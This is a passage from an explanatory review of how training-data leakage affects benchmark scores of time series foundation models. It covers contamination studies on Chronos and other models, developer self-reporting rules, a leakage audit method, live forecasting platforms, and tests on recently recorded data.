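None of these experiments measured how much leakage helps a released foundation model. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) were able to measure this for Chronos because the Chronos training files contain daily rainfall from one group of American weather stations but not from other stations in the same national network. They took about 300 stretches of 576 days from each group, all from 2010 to 2014, and had Chronos forecast the last 64 days of each stretch from the first 512. They compared the first group with the training files value by value, and 299 of its 300 stretches matched exactly.

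The usual error measures were useless here because it doesn't rain on about 73% of the days, so Chronos's median forecast was nearly always zero. Its MASE was 0.6398, the same as for a forecast of no rain at all, and the smallest and larger versions of Chronos had identical scores on at least 97% of the stretches. Yang and colleagues therefore used *cross-entropy*, the loss that Chronos minimises in training. Chronos gives a probability to each possible level of rainfall, and the loss is high when the level that occurred had a low probability.

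All four sizes of Chronos had slightly higher loss on the gauges in their training data than on the other gauges. The loss would have been lower if training on a gauge had helped. Five versions of Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama also did worse on the same gauges, although their developers don't list these records among the training data, so those gauges are probably harder to forecast.

Yang and colleagues adjusted for this difference and calculated the largest benefit from leakage that was still consistent with the data. It was 4.8% to 5.2% of the loss, depending on the size of the model, or up to 5.7% if they treated neighbouring gauges as one because they record the same storms. For one version of Chronos, a 4.8% benefit would mean that the model gave about 10% more probability to the rainfall that occurred. The study had limited power and would reliably have detected only a benefit of 11.5%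 or more. The calculated limit is lower than this because the measured difference was in the opposite direction to a benefit from leakage.

They then leaked data on purpose to see when the leakage would show up. They added 180 stretches of rainfall data, each copied a known number of times, to a training set of 8,000 ordinary stretches, and continued training six versions of four foundation models on it. A planted stretch counted as detectable if the model improved on it clearly more than on similar stretches outside the training set. The table shows how many times a model had to process an exact copy of a stretch before it became detectable.

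| Model | Exposures needed |
|---|---|
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 8 |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200 million parameters | 9 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million parameters | 10 |
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 |
| Moirai, small version | Not detectable after 320 |

In its original training, Chronos probably processed each day of these rainfall records about once and almost never processed a complete 576-day stretch. This explains why the first experiment found no benefit. The planted copies made up 19% of the training set, and the models trained on them last, so no later training could overwrite what they had learned. More exposures would probably be needed in ordinary training.

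Yang and colleagues also tested indirect leakage by adding to the training data near-copies of test series and blends of test series with other series. Only TimesFM clearly improved in both cases, so its developers have more reason to worry about related series than the rainfall result for Chronos suggests.

### Why the results differ

The benefit of leakage was 43% in Madrid, about 12% in the stock market experiment and too small to detect for the rain gauges. These results are compatible because the experiments differ in how much related data the model trained on and in what the researchers compared.

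In Madrid, almost every training series contained information about the test period. In the crash experiment, only seven of the 484 training series did, and a small model could train on them several times. In Chronos's training data, one stretch of rainfall is roughly one in ten million.

The comparison group matters just as much, because it already had indirect leakage. Yang and colleagues compared gauges in the training data with neighbouring gauges outside it. The neighbours' records had a typical correlation of 0.63 with nearby gauges that Chronos had trained on, and Chronos had also trained on weather data covering the same days. Any benefit from learning about the same storms through other series therefore applied to both groups and cancelled out. The limit of about 6% doesn't apply to this kind of benefit, which the Madrid and stock market experiments measured.

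The results for Moirai are harder to reconcile, because the published version did much better with leakage, while the small version in the planting experiment seemed to memorise nothing. Yang and colleagues describe the leaked data in GIFT-Eval's comparison as the benchmark's training portions, which are earlier values of the test series. Moirai could have learned how those series usually behave without memorising any test values. The gains were also largest for the large Moirai, which they couldn't include in the planting experiment because its training was unstable at every setting they tried.

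There is no standard correction for a score that leakage may have inflated, because the size of the benefit depends on the model, how often it processed the leaked data, and how much the test period had in common with the rest of its training set.

### Asking developers what they trained on

The easiest remedy is to ask developers what data they trained on. Shchur and colleagues require anyone who submits a pretrained model to fev-bench to report, for each task, whether the training data included any part of the dataset at the same frequency. Training on the earlier part of a series counts as leakage even if the test values were left out, because the model is no longer forecasting an unfamiliar series. Training on the same data at a different frequency doesn't count, so fev-bench allows the hourly-to-daily case that Meyer and colleagues object to.

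Shchur and colleagues consider self-reporting the only practical option for a public benchmark. GIFT-Eval and TIME rely on it too. But the solar data show that developers can miss an overlap even if they are honest and careful.

Organisers also have to decide what to do with a score once a developer has reported an overlap. They can label it, as GIFT-Eval does, or replace it, in which case the choice of replacement affects how far the model's overall score falls. Suppose a model's error is half that of the seasonal naive forecast on all 100 tasks of a benchmark, so its skill score is 50%, and its developer reports an overlap on ten of them. Replacing those ten scores with the seasonal naive forecast's, as fev-bench does for failed runs, would lower the skill score to 46.4%. Replacing them with the scores of a good model without leakage, whose errors are 55% of the naive forecast's, would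 lower it to 49.5%.

The two leading models on fev-bench were only one point apart in October 2026, so a harsh replacement rule could easily make an honest developer lose several places to a less honest one. A mild rule does the developer little harm, but part of the model's score then comes from another model's forecasts.

### Auditing the models

An auditor could instead try to detect leakage from a model's behaviour. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) briefly train a foundation model on the dataset in question. If the model was already trained on that dataset, they expect its error to fall quickly while its parameters hardly change, so they divide the fall in error by the distance the parameters moved. If the error falls by 20% in two models, but the first model's parameters move a quarter as far as the other's, the first model's ratio is four times as high and leakage is more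 likely in that model.

An easy dataset can produce the same pattern, so the audit also runs reference models on it. These include two small untrained networks, a combination of statistical methods, and a network trained on photographs. None has trained on other time series, so they show how quickly a model without leakage would adapt. A simple classifier then turns the differences between the audited model and the reference models into a probability of leakage.

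Li and colleagues tested the audit on six foundation models and 137 datasets, using the developers' documentation to label each dataset as leaked or clean. The audit's average accuracy on leaked and clean datasets, counting both groups equally, was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than the other methods they tried, most of which look for an unusually low error and were close to guessing. The labels are also imperfect, because the documentation can miss the kind of hidden copies described above.

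Li and colleagues then ran the audit on the 50 datasets of TIME, which they assumed were new to all six models. It wrongly reported leakage in eight of the 300 model-dataset pairs. This low error rate is only limited reassurance, because they had set the threshold high to avoid false accusations. An audit that rarely reports leakage will make few mistakes on clean data, even if it misses most of the leakage elsewhere. At 60% accuracy, it can help an organiser decide where to look, but it can't settle whether a particular score is fair.

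### Waiting for the answers

Several groups now run permanent platforms that, like the M6 competition, collect forecasts before the outcomes occur. TS-Arena collects forecasts for three datasets from one domain. Impermanent has tested four foundation models, including Chronos-2, on activity from the software site GitHub, such as the number of stars and code changes that projects receive.

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest of these platforms, which collects 17 public datasets from 11 domains, including river levels, bicycle hire, cryptocurrency prices and earthquakes. Each model forecasts from the data available at the time, and the platform scores the forecasts once the real values arrive. A model added later gets no scores for earlier periods, because its developers could already know the results.

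Wen and colleagues published the first month's results for ten of the datasets. The other seven sometimes had gaps because of data collection problems. The table gives each model's average rank among 12 methods, first for its predicted distribution (measured by CRPS) and then for its point forecast (measured by root mean squared error, RMSE).

| Model | Average rank (CRPS) | Average rank (RMSE) |
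|---|---|---|
| Moirai 2.0 | 2.30 | 4.70 |
| Toto 1.0 | 2.95 | 10.70 |
| Sundial | 3.15 | 6.40 |
| TiRex | 7.05 | 4.00 |
| Chronos-2 | 7.25 | 3.80 |
| ARIMA | 8.70 | 7.45 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 9.20 | 3.30 |

Wen and colleagues emphasise the CRPS ranking because it almost reverses the order on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, where Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 lead. They conclude that results on fixed test sets may not carry over to real use.

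That conclusion is premature. By RMSE, the same three models also lead on the live data. It would also be odd for TimesFM 2.5 to have the best point forecasts but predict the range of outcomes worse than ARIMA. The platform treats a model that supplies only a point forecast as completely certain, which results in a poor CRPS, and this may be the cause. Wen and colleagues also report four weekly CRPS rankings, in which the lead passed between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 and TabPFN-TS but never went to Moirai 2.0. With ten datasets, a live ranking can change a lot from one period to the next, and a longer record will show whether the reversal was real.

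### The price of recent data

Testers without a live platform can use data recorded after a model's release, but they may have to wait a long time for enough of it. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, forecast carbon emissions per unit of electricity in nine Nordic regions, 96 hours ahead. Nicolaysen compared Chronos-2 and two versions of Timestral with an ARIMA-type model and boosted trees, and fixed the analysis in advance, including how large a difference would count as a result.

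On 361 daily forecasts from 2025, the foundation models' average percentage error was 0.95 to 1.35 points lower than the older methods'. But the models might have been trained on these data. Timestral came out in mid-October 2026, so by early November there were only 14 later days from which to forecast. On those days the foundation models' errors were again lower, by 0.73 to 1.33 points, but with so few days the study could reliably detect only differences of about three points or more, so it reported the result as "not determined".

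In one region, the series stayed constant throughout those two weeks, so nearly every method forecast it perfectly. By the study's formula, detecting a difference of one point would take about 70 daily forecasts, or ten weeks. A new leading model appears every few months, so a model tested for that long will often be out of date by the end.

Recent data can also be easier or harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to leakage. Yang and colleagues collected rainfall data from after June 2024, which Chronos could not have trained on, and the model did much better on it than on the older records. If they had relied on this comparison alone, leakage would have seemed to make forecasts worse.

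*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pan and Ezzat, 2026) tested four foundation models on electricity prices from a well-known 2014 competition dataset and on American prices from 2025. Datadog's Toto was the best on the old data, but on the new data it ranked behind Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS when all three could use covariates. Leakage could explain the change in ranking, but Pan and Ezzat point out that the two markets also differ.

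### New dates, familiar domains

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, combined recent data with a broader choice of domains. They collected seven groups of series that institutions publish continuously and had 13 methods forecast from 1 January 2026. They say the six pretrained models among these methods were all released before that date. The table compares the best classical method with the best pretrained model in each group, by average MASE.

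| Group | Series | Best classical method | Best pretrained model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia views, daily | 500 | 0.928 | 0.689 | −26% |
| Wikipedia views, weekly | 500 | 1.499 | 1.073 | −28% |
| Wikipedia views, monthly | 500 | 0.746 | 0.620 | −17% |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.191 | 1.043 | −12% |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.024 | 0.895 | −13% |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.045 | 1.155 | +11% |
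| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 | 2.390 | −1% |

Pretrained models won five of the seven groups. On Danish electricity, the old Theta method ranked first, but its lead over the best pretrained models was too small to be reliable. On exchange rates, all the methods, including the seasonal naive forecast, were indistinguishable. If the release dates are right, direct leakage was impossible, so the five wins are good evidence that pretrained models can forecast series whose future they have not been trained on.

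Moghadasi and Ghaderi then looked for why the advantage varied so much, but statistical features did not explain it. Weather had by far the strongest seasonality but only a moderate gain, while daily Wikipedia views and exchange rates had very different results despite having the same high entropy.

The gains matched what the models had trained on. They were largest for Wikipedia page views, the main source of real data for the first TimesFM. Although that model had not trained on the page views of January 2026, it had trained on millions of earlier series that behave like them.

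Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared six pretrained models with one another on the same series, because Wikipedia traffic might suit all such models. The two versions of TimesFM ranked on average 0.53 places above the three versions of Chronos on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 places above them in the other domains. Both families forecast the same series, so this difference can't come from the series being easy or hard in general.

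The evidence is suggestive, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe the effect as modest. On monthly Wikipedia views, Chronos-2 and TimesFM had nearly the same error, 0.620 and 0.621. Part of the large gain on Wikipedia came from the weakness of the classical methods there. On weekly views, the best pretrained model's advantage falls from 28% to 11% when it is compared with a neural network trained on the test series' own history, which had an error of 1.202. The study also made only one forecast per series, and every forecast started on New Year's Day, when electricity use in particular is unusual.

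Whether familiarity with a domain should count as leakage is debatable. Yang and colleagues point out that learning about a domain is the purpose of pretraining. Someone forecasting Wikipedia traffic has good reason to choose a model trained on a lot of it. But someone with factory readings wants to know how well a model forecasts data unlike anything in its training set, and a test on recent Wikipedia views can't measure that.

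Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore want benchmarks to hold out whole domains as well as recent dates. This requires developers to describe their models' training data in enough detail to show which domains are new to each model. Timestral leads all three general benchmarks, but its software repository does not identify the training data or give the data's end date.
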